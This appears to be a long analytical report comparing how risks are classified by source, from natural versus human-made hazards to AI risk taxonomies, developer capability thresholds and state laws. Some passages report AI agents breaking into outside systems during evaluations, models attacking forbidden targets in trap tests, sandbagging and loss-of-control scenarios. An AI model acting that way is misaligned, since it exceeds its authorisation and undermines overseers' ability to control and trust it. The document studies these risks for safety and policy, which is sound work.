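In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, Siegrist and Berthold (2024) surveyed 531 people in Germany. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents gave four human-made hazards, including artificial sweeteners and pesticides, an average risk of 3.8. They gave four hazards with little human intervention, including lightning and swimming accidents, an average of 3.1. The gap is fairly large, at roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the two groups were not matched for harm. Drowning typically kills several hundred people a year in Germany, whereas it is hard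 to attribute any deaths to approved sweeteners, so the ratings probably don't reflect the number of deaths.

Siegrist and Berthold also found that people with a Romantic view of nature, who see it as good and superior to human works, tended to worry more about human-made hazards. The link with worry about natural hazards was weaker. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing that what comes from nature can't be bad in principle, which is false, since deadly viruses occur naturally. These findings are better evidence of bias than the oil spills, although this kind of survey can't show that the Romantic view caused the worry.

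### Concern about extinction

Most studies of how people judge extinction have not tested whether its source affects their judgement. In one study in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 1,251 British participants considered catastrophes that killed 80 or 100 per cent of a population. The researchers varied factors such as whether the victims were animals and how good the future would otherwise be, but not whether nature or people caused the catastrophe.

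Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies, one in China and four in the United States, with 143 to 1,000 participants each. They too asked about extinction in general. In the largest study, Americans who were first asked about a risk to a city of a million people set a lower bar for making extinction the top priority. The median probability of extinction they required was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. But the two groups divided resources between preventing extinction and other problems almost identically (a standardised difference of 0.07). Public priorities may therefore be a poor guide to how people would weigh the risks after thinking about them.

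Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 58 per cent of British adults would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or similar weapons, 10 per cent natural disasters and about 9 per cent AI. The low figure for natural disasters does not necessarily reflect a bias against human causes, since Ord also considers natural risks much smaller than human-caused ones. The low figure for AI also suggests that people do not simply fear whatever humans make.

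### Bias or a reasonable response

Those who call the extra concern a bias can point out that acting on it may lead to more deaths. Suppose the same money could prevent either ten deaths from floods or six deaths from chemical leaks. An agency that chose the leaks because the public found them more upsetting would let four more people die. To defend the choice, it would have to value preventing a death from a leak at least two-thirds more than preventing a death from a flood.

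Someone might accept that valuation because a leak involves wrongdoing as well as death. This is a moral view, and an experiment can't show that it is mistaken. The National Academies' *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk* lists 40 features that may affect how people see hazards. Human cause, blame and preventability are separate entries, and combining them under "source" makes it hard to tell which one people care about. If an agency wants to give extra weight to deaths from wrongdoing, it should state the weight so that people who disagree can challenge it.

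Preventability is a weaker reason to classify risks by source. Harm that people cause is often easier to prevent than natural harm, but not always. A small country might protect a village from landslides much more cheaply than it could prevent a nuclear war between two larger countries. An agency can estimate each measure's cost and chance of success directly, instead of inferring them from the risk's source.

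People may judge a leak from an oil platform more harshly than a natural seep because they expect the platform to leak again. A platform that leaked once might have a careless owner, which is a good reason to inspect it, but natural seeps can also release oil year after year. An experiment could test this explanation by telling participants that both kinds of leak were equally likely to recur. It could also include a platform whose crew had taken every reasonable precaution. If participants still judged that leak more harshly than the seep, neither repetition nor wrongdoing would explain the difference, and bias would become a more likely explanation.

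The public may sometimes be right that disasters with equal physical damage can cause unequal harm. CARISMAND's *The impact and consequences of man-made disasters as compared to natural hazards* (2018) summarises older research linking human-made disasters to more severe health effects, especially chronic stress. *Belief in a Just What?* cites evidence that people respond with more altruism and community support when they attribute a disaster to nature. People harmed by an industrial leak might therefore be worse off than victims of an equally destructive flood, although this would not apply to birds. As with Buffalo Creek, though, something other than the source may explain the difference. If the extra distress is real, officials should count it as damage and pay for treatment.

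None of these reasons requires classifying risks mainly by source. Hohenemser and colleagues included intentionality as one of several descriptors, and a risk register could likewise have an entry for fault. Officials could leave that entry blank until investigators had finished, so a laboratory at fault would have less to gain from quickly and falsely blaming infected meat.

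## Human and AI sources in classifications of AI risk

The source of an oil leak can be nature or people. When an AI system causes harm, the source could also be the system itself, because it may have taken a step that nobody told it to take. Researchers disagree about whether to name the system, its makers or its users as the source, so their classifications of AI risk often put the same event in different classes.

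### One database, two classifications

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that propose frameworks or lists of AI risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain and expand the database.

The first search produced 17,288 records. Software used the team's early decisions to predict which records were relevant, so the team could stop after screening 7,945 of them. The team found 43 documents through this search, citations and experts' suggestions. Experts recommended the other 31 between May 2024 and December 2025.

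Some of the documents explained how risks arise, while others listed kinds of harm. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both approaches into one scheme, so they classified the risks twice. Their Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by which entity causes it, whether the result is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy groups the risks into seven areas of harm, divided into 24 subdomains. They built each taxonomy by testing a published scheme on a sample of risks and revising it until it covered all the relevant ones.

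About 86 per cent of the risks came with enough information for the causal classification:

| Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Is the result intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other or unclear 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These figures come from the supplement. The paper itself also gives 37 per cent for humans in one passage and 21 per cent for "other" in another, but a one-point difference is unimportant.

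In the database, risks from people tend to be intentional and risks from AI systems unintentional. According to totals calculated from the supplement's figures, about 23 per cent of the risks are intentional and come from people, about 20 per cent are unintentional and come from AI, and at most about 10 per cent are intentional and come from AI.

Slattery and colleagues recorded how each document presented a risk, but not how likely or severe the risk was, so the shares don't show that AI systems are slightly more dangerous than people. A rude chatbot counts as much as an engineered pandemic. The shares also depend on how finely each document divides its list. A document that describes five kinds of fraud adds five risks with a human source, where a single mention of fraud would add one.

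Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks caused by humans through training requirements and risks caused by AI through technical standards. This division seems too neat because, as they also point out, many "AI risks" require people to act during design, development or governance, and a technical standard only works if people follow it.

### How a risk becomes "human" or "AI"

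Slattery and colleagues' causal scheme began as a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who separated dangers that arise inside an AI system from dangers that come from outside it. The coders found it difficult to say how much the "cause" of a risk included, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". An expert who reviewed the new version objected that "actor" might confuse AI agents with AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor. Slattery and colleagues settled on "entity", which applies whether or not the thing that causes the harm can make choices.

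Ordinary cases can also be difficult to classify by source. Suppose a company trains a recruitment system on poor data, and the system rejects qualified women. Slattery and colleagues mention the choice of poor training data as a human cause, but they name AI as the cause when a risk arises from a system's own decisions. Both descriptions fit the recruitment system, so a coder who follows the wording of the original document will choose whichever cause its author stressed. Most authors stressed the system, and Slattery and colleagues attributed 71 per cent of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI and 13 per cent to people.

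They also define intent more broadly than in everyday use, counting a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Under this definition, a company that automates its offices to save money, and expects to dismiss half its staff, causes unemployment intentionally even if it regrets doing so. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put this at their middle level of intent, where people foresee a harm but don't want it.

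One person coded each risk and discussed some of them with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outside coders would put the same risks in the same classes. In a trial, two team members agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 records, but the trial did not cover which entity causes a risk. The scheme has not yet been shown to meet Howard and Longstaff's criterion that a classification should be repeatable.

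### Sources in a list of harms

Slattery and colleagues intended the Domain Taxonomy to classify risks by effect, but the name of its fourth domain, "Malicious actors & misuse", describes a source. The domain covers large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons, and fraud.

Suppose two websites publish the same false story about a vaccine, one because a chatbot made it up by mistake and the other because a propagandist ordered it. Readers come away with the same false belief, but the first case belongs under "Misinformation" and the second under "Malicious actors & misuse". Documents in the database attribute 87 per cent of the risks of false or misleading information to AI, and 72 per cent of the risks in the subdomain that includes disinformation to people.

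A pandemic has no domain of its own. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, the risk belongs with weapons, under malicious actors. If the system releases the virus for its own purposes, the risk belongs in the seventh domain, on AI safety and failures, which has a subdomain for systems that pursue their own goals. That domain also has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from malicious people, systems with the wrong goals and malfunctions, so both cases might reasonably go there.

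This mixture of source, capability and effect is a minor problem for someone who uses the 24 subdomains as a checklist. It is a bigger problem for someone who counts the entries to learn which harms receive the most attention, because some of the subdomains are sources of harm rather than types of harm.

### Three catastrophes that differ in who acts

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates each risk on seven dimensions instead of giving it a single class:

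- *Intent*: whether the harm is deliberate.
- *Competency*: whether the AI system succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do want.
- *Entity*: whether the risk comes from people, AI or a combination.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent causes the harm or several cause it by interacting.
- *Linearity*: whether events follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascading failures.
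- *Reach*: whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity or spills over to others.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin applies these to six risks. Three of them are the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyber offence, and a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent system. In his summary table, they differ only in intent and entity:

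| Risk | Intent | Entity | The other five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Intentional | Humans | Competent, single agent, linear, internalised, first-order |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Variable | The same |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | The same |

CBRN misuse and cyber offence differ only in entity (whether the source is a human or an AI), because Chin thinks AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Sudden loss of control differs from both in intent as well. It could still involve the same weapon as CBRN misuse, since the system in Chin's loss-of-control scenario makes bioweapons and drones.

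These catastrophes differ in more than their source. Chin's dimensions leave out most of what a classification by effect would include, such as how many people die and which critical systems fail. His three examples end in mass casualties, damage to infrastructure and human extinction, so a classification by outcome would separate them.

Some of the shared ratings are also doubtful. An "internalised" harm mostly affects those directly involved in the activity, but the victims of a biological attack are usually outsiders. "Linear" suits the anthrax letters of 2001, Chin's historical comparison, because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but a contagious virus spreads through the kind of feedback he calls non-linear. These corrections would apply whether a terrorist or an AI system released the virus, so they wouldn't separate the two cases.

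Chin gives inconsistent ratings for a gradual loss of control, in which people come to depend on many AI systems. Its competency is "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table, and its order is "variable" in the text but "first-order" in the table. The text seems right about competency, because systems that keep failing could weaken a society, as could systems that work too well.

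The scheme is most useful for finding preventive measures. To prevent intentional harm, Chin suggests that companies check who their customers are and disrupt malicious use. For unintentional harm, he suggests better accountability and analysis of past failures. When an AI is the entity causing harm, he recommends making agents' activity more visible or building systems that don't act as agents. This only partly supports the argument that prevention depends on source, because Chin also treats a model's capabilities as the hazard in all three cases. Reducing a model's ability to design viruses, for example, could help regardless of who or what would have used that ability.

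### Agency and accountability

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) classifies catastrophes by the AI system's power and by the agents involved. It starts from Torres's distinction between error and terror, and adds a category for people who accept a small risk of disaster for personal gain, such as company owners who put profit before safety. Other classes cover an AI system's own errors, systems whose goals conflict with human values, systems that serve malevolent people, and interactions among many agents.

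They think the location of agency shows where to aim prevention, whether at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI system itself. They expect AI's power to grow steadily, so they think power indicates how much time there is to prepare. Their table gives examples of human error and human terror only for narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks. Above that level, nearly all the examples involve an AI system with aims of its own. Their scheme therefore links source and capability, although people could also make mistakes with a very powerful system.

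Turchin and Denkenberger also include catastrophes that happen because an AI system did not exist or did not act to prevent them. The missing or inactive AI system is a failure of prevention rather than a source, by the same reasoning that keeps an asteroid in the natural class when there is no spacecraft to deflect it.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually result from errors at several levels, but think most have a main contributor, which should receive most of the preventive effort. Their example of an Uber self-driving car crash shows how hard it can be to identify that contributor. They list the crash as human error because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but a few paragraphs later they use it to argue for improving the AI system's ability to recognise pedestrians. Both points are sensible, but they imply different main contributors.

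Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask who is accountable instead of who or what acted. They use a series of questions about the creators of an AI technology that harms society:

| Question | Answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Did one unified group create it? | No | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the group expect a major effect on society? | No | Bigger than expected |
| Did it expect a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected |
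| Did it intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | Wilful indifference |
| Did it act mainly for a state? | No | Criminal weaponisation |
| Did it act mainly for a state? | Yes | State weaponisation |

Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions. A "yes" to any question but the last leads to the next one, so every case falls into some category, as in the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering every case isn't enough, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do that but teach us nothing. They chose accountability because it helps show where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

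An AI system is never the accountable party in this scheme. If a company's system killed people to protect its own objectives, the class would depend on what the company had expected. This keeps attention on people a regulator can reach, but it leaves out the system's aims, which engineers would need to know to stop it. The creators' expectations can also be hard to establish. A company that foresaw a substantial risk has a reason to deny it, because "worse than expected" is a less damaging label than "wilful indifference".

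### Harm from many systems at once

In May 2010 American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and recovered within half an hour. Chin cites an official investigation that traced this "flash crash" to one very large sell order and the selling by high-speed trading algorithms that followed. Critch and Russell use it as an example of diffused responsibility, because the algorithms belonged to many companies. Naming the first order as the source would leave out the algorithms that made the fall so steep, and no single company had created the interaction between them.

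Critch and Russell imagine a much worse case, which they call a production web. Companies automate their management because those that automate more slowly fail. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with each other and make everything they need without human workers. They keep using up farmland, water and oxygen after this stops benefiting people. Nobody plans this, and no single system takes over. "Human" and "AI" are both poor labels for the source, because competition between people led to the automation and the companies' software now makes the decisions.

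*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or permanent decline. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The two differ in where the disruption starts (one system or many), how it spreads (through almost everything at once or along particular routes) and how it develops (in one accelerating direction or through interacting problems).

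Only the first of these concerns source, and it separates one AI system from many, not AI from people. In Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe, set in 2040, propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who ordered the attack, but this hardly matters, because a less fragile society might have recovered from the blackout whoever caused it.

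A critic could object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since trade and travel resumed afterwards.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but considers the complexity realistic, and wants researchers to develop early-warning signs and simulations. Until they do, it will be hard to say which social problems belong in the class. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that they all belong, and leaves open how to set the threshold at which they become dangerous.

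The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks leads to different policies. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risks, like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would watch different parts of society and share what they found. Knowing whether a person or an AI system was to blame for each small disruption might help one of these bodies, but it wouldn't show how close society as a whole was to collapse.

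### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report sorts risks into only three groups, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains. Malicious use is when someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when AI systems fail or operate outside their intended limits. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from the widespread use of AI.

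Malicious use is defined by a person's intent, malfunctions by how the system behaves, and systemic risks by the scale of its use. These categories can therefore overlap. If thousands of companies rely on AI systems that sometimes fail, the resulting harm could count as both a malfunction and a systemic risk.

Malfunctions are a particularly mixed group. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* gives misleading information as an example, while IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists loss of control in the same group. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has failed to do what its makers wanted, whereas a system that escapes their control may be competently doing something they never wanted. Chin's competency dimension separates these cases, which matters because making a system more capable might correct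 the date but make the escape worse.

The virus from the beginning shows how the schemes compare. In one case, terrorists use a company's general-purpose AI system to make and release it. In the other, a highly capable system from the same company releases it without being told to. Assume that the company expected its system to have a major effect on society but didn't want it to hurt anyone:

| Scheme | Terrorists use the system | The system acts without instructions |
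|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional | AI, intentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Malicious actors & misuse, or AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI system safety, failures & limitations |
| Chin | CBRN misuse | Sudden loss of control |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human terror | AI with goals that conflict with human values |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunction |
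| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |

Critch and Russell's questions can put both cases in one class, because they are about the system's creators and the same company created it in both cases. The terrorist case would move to another class if terrorists who had modified the system counted as its creators. Slattery and colleagues' subdomain for dangerous capabilities could also hold both cases, because it depends on what the system can do. Grouping the cases is useful to a regulator who wants the company to test for dangerous abilities before release, since the company can do this without predicting who will use them. It is less useful to the police, who can make arrests only in the terrorist case.

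### AI agents that entered real systems

In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents, which can plan and use software tools to carry out a task, had entered other organisations' real computer systems during evaluations. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they are a better test of the distinction between human and AI sources than an imagined takeover.

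The intrusion is hard to classify by source because people set the task, a misconfiguration in the test opened a way out, and the model took a step that nobody had authorised. It would not have happened without all three, so asking which one was necessary doesn't identify a single source.

Everyday comparisons support different views of whether the agent is the source of the risk. The agent resembles a burglar who walks through an unlocked door, because it selects its own route. Most people would call the burglar the source of the theft and the unlocked door a weakness. But the agent also resembles a car with a faulty brake that rolls out of an open garage, because its makers were responsible for keeping it in. Most people would blame whoever left the car there.

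It also matters whether the model treated a real system as part of the exercise. If it did, it was doing roughly what people had asked, but to the wrong target. There is a stronger case for naming the model as the source of the unauthorised step if it carried on despite clear signs that the system belonged to an outsider. The damage could be identical in both cases, so an investigator can't use it to tell them apart.

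The classifications treat the intrusion differently, depending on which part of it they emphasise. Under Slattery and colleagues' scheme, a coder could attribute it to people because of the misconfiguration, or to AI because of the model's choice. "Other" may be the best label, since it includes risks from the interaction of people and AI. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, not just developers, are using it, so a test of an unreleased model falls before deployment. No combination of entity and intent at that stage accounts for more than 3 per cent of their database. The documents they collected contained little about harm to outsiders while a model is still being tested.

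Under Chin's competency dimension, the model would count as competent because it succeeded at something its developer didn't want. The dimension doesn't cover the people who failed to contain the model. Under the International AI Safety Report's grouping, the incident would be a malfunction, but it would be malicious use if a criminal had used the same model to enter the same system.

Critch and Russell's scheme covers only harm to society as a whole, but one can apply its questions to smaller harms. The first such intrusion might count as "bigger than expected", a class they illustrate with a laboratory leak. After the disclosures, a developer who repeated the test without fixing it would be closer to wilful indifference. As with climate change, an identical event can fall into a different class once people know more.

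An incident report can keep the parts separate:

| What contributed | Who or what contributed it | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The task | People | Clearer limits on what the agent may do |
| The way out | People, by misconfiguring the test | Independent checks that the test is isolated |
| The unauthorised step | The model | Changes to training, and monitoring that can stop the agent |

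The three entries would be more useful to a developer than a single label of "human" or "AI", because fixing one problem leaves the others in place. If the test were perfectly isolated, the developer might not discover a model's habit of exceeding its instructions until after release. A better-behaved model might still do damage if someone gave it the wrong target.

An organisation whose systems have been breached has to secure them whether the intruder was a person or an AI. It would still want to know the source, because a criminal might come back or sell what they had taken, whereas if an AI broke in during a test, its developer can stop the test.

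## Capability thresholds in AI company policies and laws

AI developers want to know what a model could do before it, or anyone using it, causes harm. Many of their safety policies therefore rely on *capability thresholds*. The policy names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems, and the developer tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further.

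Capability thresholds classify models by what they can do, but companies and lawmakers have also had to consider the source of the risk, because they can't choose safeguards without asking who or what might use a capability.

### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including work on the system itself). For each, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either threshold, and also during development for a Critical model.

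Capability thresholds start from effects. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It works out how AI could lead to such harm before naming a capability to test.

Testing begins with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out the ability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get from it. Even when a model scores high, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence before making a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

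An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar rule. The company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy one that had passed them if it had put stricter safeguards in place and checked that they were enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models.

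Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework grouped them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend). Each level describes an ability, but two of the groups, misuse and misalignment, are sources of risk.

### Two decisions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. A model is rated Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

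Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and it found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system.

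OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development, strengthened its protections, and judged them sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

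Even a Critical threshold only changes what a developer has to show before going ahead. In this case, OpenAI itself judged both the model's ability and the safeguards. It may have judged them well, but it had a commercial interest in the result.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That was sensible in a doubtful case, since a model just below the threshold is hardly safer than one just above it.

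Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. It had revised the CB-2 threshold in May to more closely match the danger it had in mind. Such a revision can change a model's classification even if its capabilities stay the same.

### The same ability in different hands

Some capability thresholds include the source of a risk in their definitions by specifying who would use the model, so testers have to assume a particular user before measuring the ability. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could help a "novice", someone with basic technical training, to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering itself. A model that gave experts useful help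 with known threats, but that novices couldn't follow, might reach neither threshold. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

The source matters even more once a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI identified two ways in which Astra's cyber ability could do severe harm, and prepared for them differently:

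| | A malicious person uses the model | The model acts without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguards | Refusals, software that detects misuse, restricted access | Alignment training, monitoring of the model's reasoning, automatic stops |
| When OpenAI needs them | Mainly once people have access | During internal development as well as after release |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused 59% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its rules | Tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trap tests |
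| Result for Astra | Refused 91.5% | Made no attempts |

Screening customers does not stop a model from misbehaving on its developer's own computers. Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as people intend, may not stop a criminal who persuades the model that an attack is an authorised security test. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate risks that call for different policies, so by their standard criminal misuse and the model's own misbehaviour are two risks, although both depend on the same ability.

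The first pathway also involves the adaptive opponent that Brown and Cox described. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, and OpenAI might block the account after the third attempt. But the example shows why a fairly high refusal rate isn't enough without monitoring.

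Some safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. A model that can't reach the internet can't attack a hospital's network, whether a criminal instructs it to or it is pursuing a misaligned goal.

OpenAI doesn't require both sets of safeguards at every threshold. At the High level for biology, it asks for security controls and protection against misuse. At the High level for cybersecurity, it adds protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model able to work alone for a long time and get past its isolation and monitoring could prevent the company from tracking every other risk. At the High level for self-improvement, it lists only security controls.

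### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The trap tests in the table measured a *propensity*, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way rather than its ability to do so. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. A model could attack those targets instead of solving its task. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the results describe the models rather than the products that include those safeguards.

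Astra was the better hacker of the two models but apparently less inclined to break the rules. It therefore belongs in the more dangerous class if models are classified by capability, but in the less dangerous one if they are classified by propensity.

Which ranking matters depends on the source. To use invented figures, suppose model A tries to break into forbidden systems during half of its difficult tasks and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts. Model B tries in only 1 per cent of tasks but succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts:

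| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it tries, if left alone | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of a break-in per task, if left alone | 5% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a break-in when a criminal directs it to try | 10% | 80% |

Model A is about six times as likely as model B to break in on its own. But model B is eight times as dangerous as model A if a criminal uses them, because the criminal supplies the intention and the model needs only the ability. This assumes that neither model refuses the criminal's requests. Refusals would reduce this danger.

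A capability test therefore comes closer to measuring the danger from misuse than the danger from the model's own conduct. To assess the latter, a developer needs to know the model's propensity to misbehave, which is harder to establish. One success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will never misbehave. A model that broke the rules in 3 per cent of cases would still pass 100 independent tests without a violation about one time in twenty. It might also behave differently if it recognised the test. OpenAI calls this problem sandbagging, defines it as an "ability and propensity" to perform differently under evaluation, and lists it as an area for research.

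OpenAI has since arranged for outsiders to examine its models' propensities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would apply before a model reached any particular threshold, which seems right if the concern is how training shapes a model's behaviour.

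### Capabilities, propensities and settings in European rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of systemic risk. Affordances are features of the setting in which people use a model, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

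"Source" has a wider meaning in the Code than in most of the classifications above. It covers anything that contributes to a risk, so an ability is a source even though it doesn't start the harm by itself.

It is useful to consider a model's setting separately from its abilities and tendencies because a developer can change the setting without changing the model. A model that is good at breaking into computers and sometimes exceeds its instructions can do little damage on a sealed test machine, but the same model could do a great deal with an internet connection and a company's passwords. A capability threshold alone would put both cases in the same class.

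The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by both capability and effects. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) quotes the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, health, safety or fundamental rights. According to an introductory passage of the Act, these risks grow with capability and reach, and also depend on misuse, reliability, autonomy, access to tools and how a model is released.

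The Code names four risks that developers should always consider, which Chin lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This list again mixes bases of classification, since cyber offence is something a model can help with and loss of control describes who is acting. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

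### Deaths, damage and human involvement in state law

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest of these developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous. The amount of computing is a rough proxy for capability that developers can calculate before testing a model.

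California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its effects, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would meet this threshold but fall well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

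Besides meeting the threshold for victims, the harm must come about in one of three ways. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

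New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the same year with a slightly different definition of "critical harm":

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Financial damage | More than 1 billion dollars | At least 1 billion dollars |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Creation or use of one |
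| Independent conduct by the model | Cyberattack or one of four kinds of crime | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or helping with one |
| Escape from control | Listed separately | Not listed separately |

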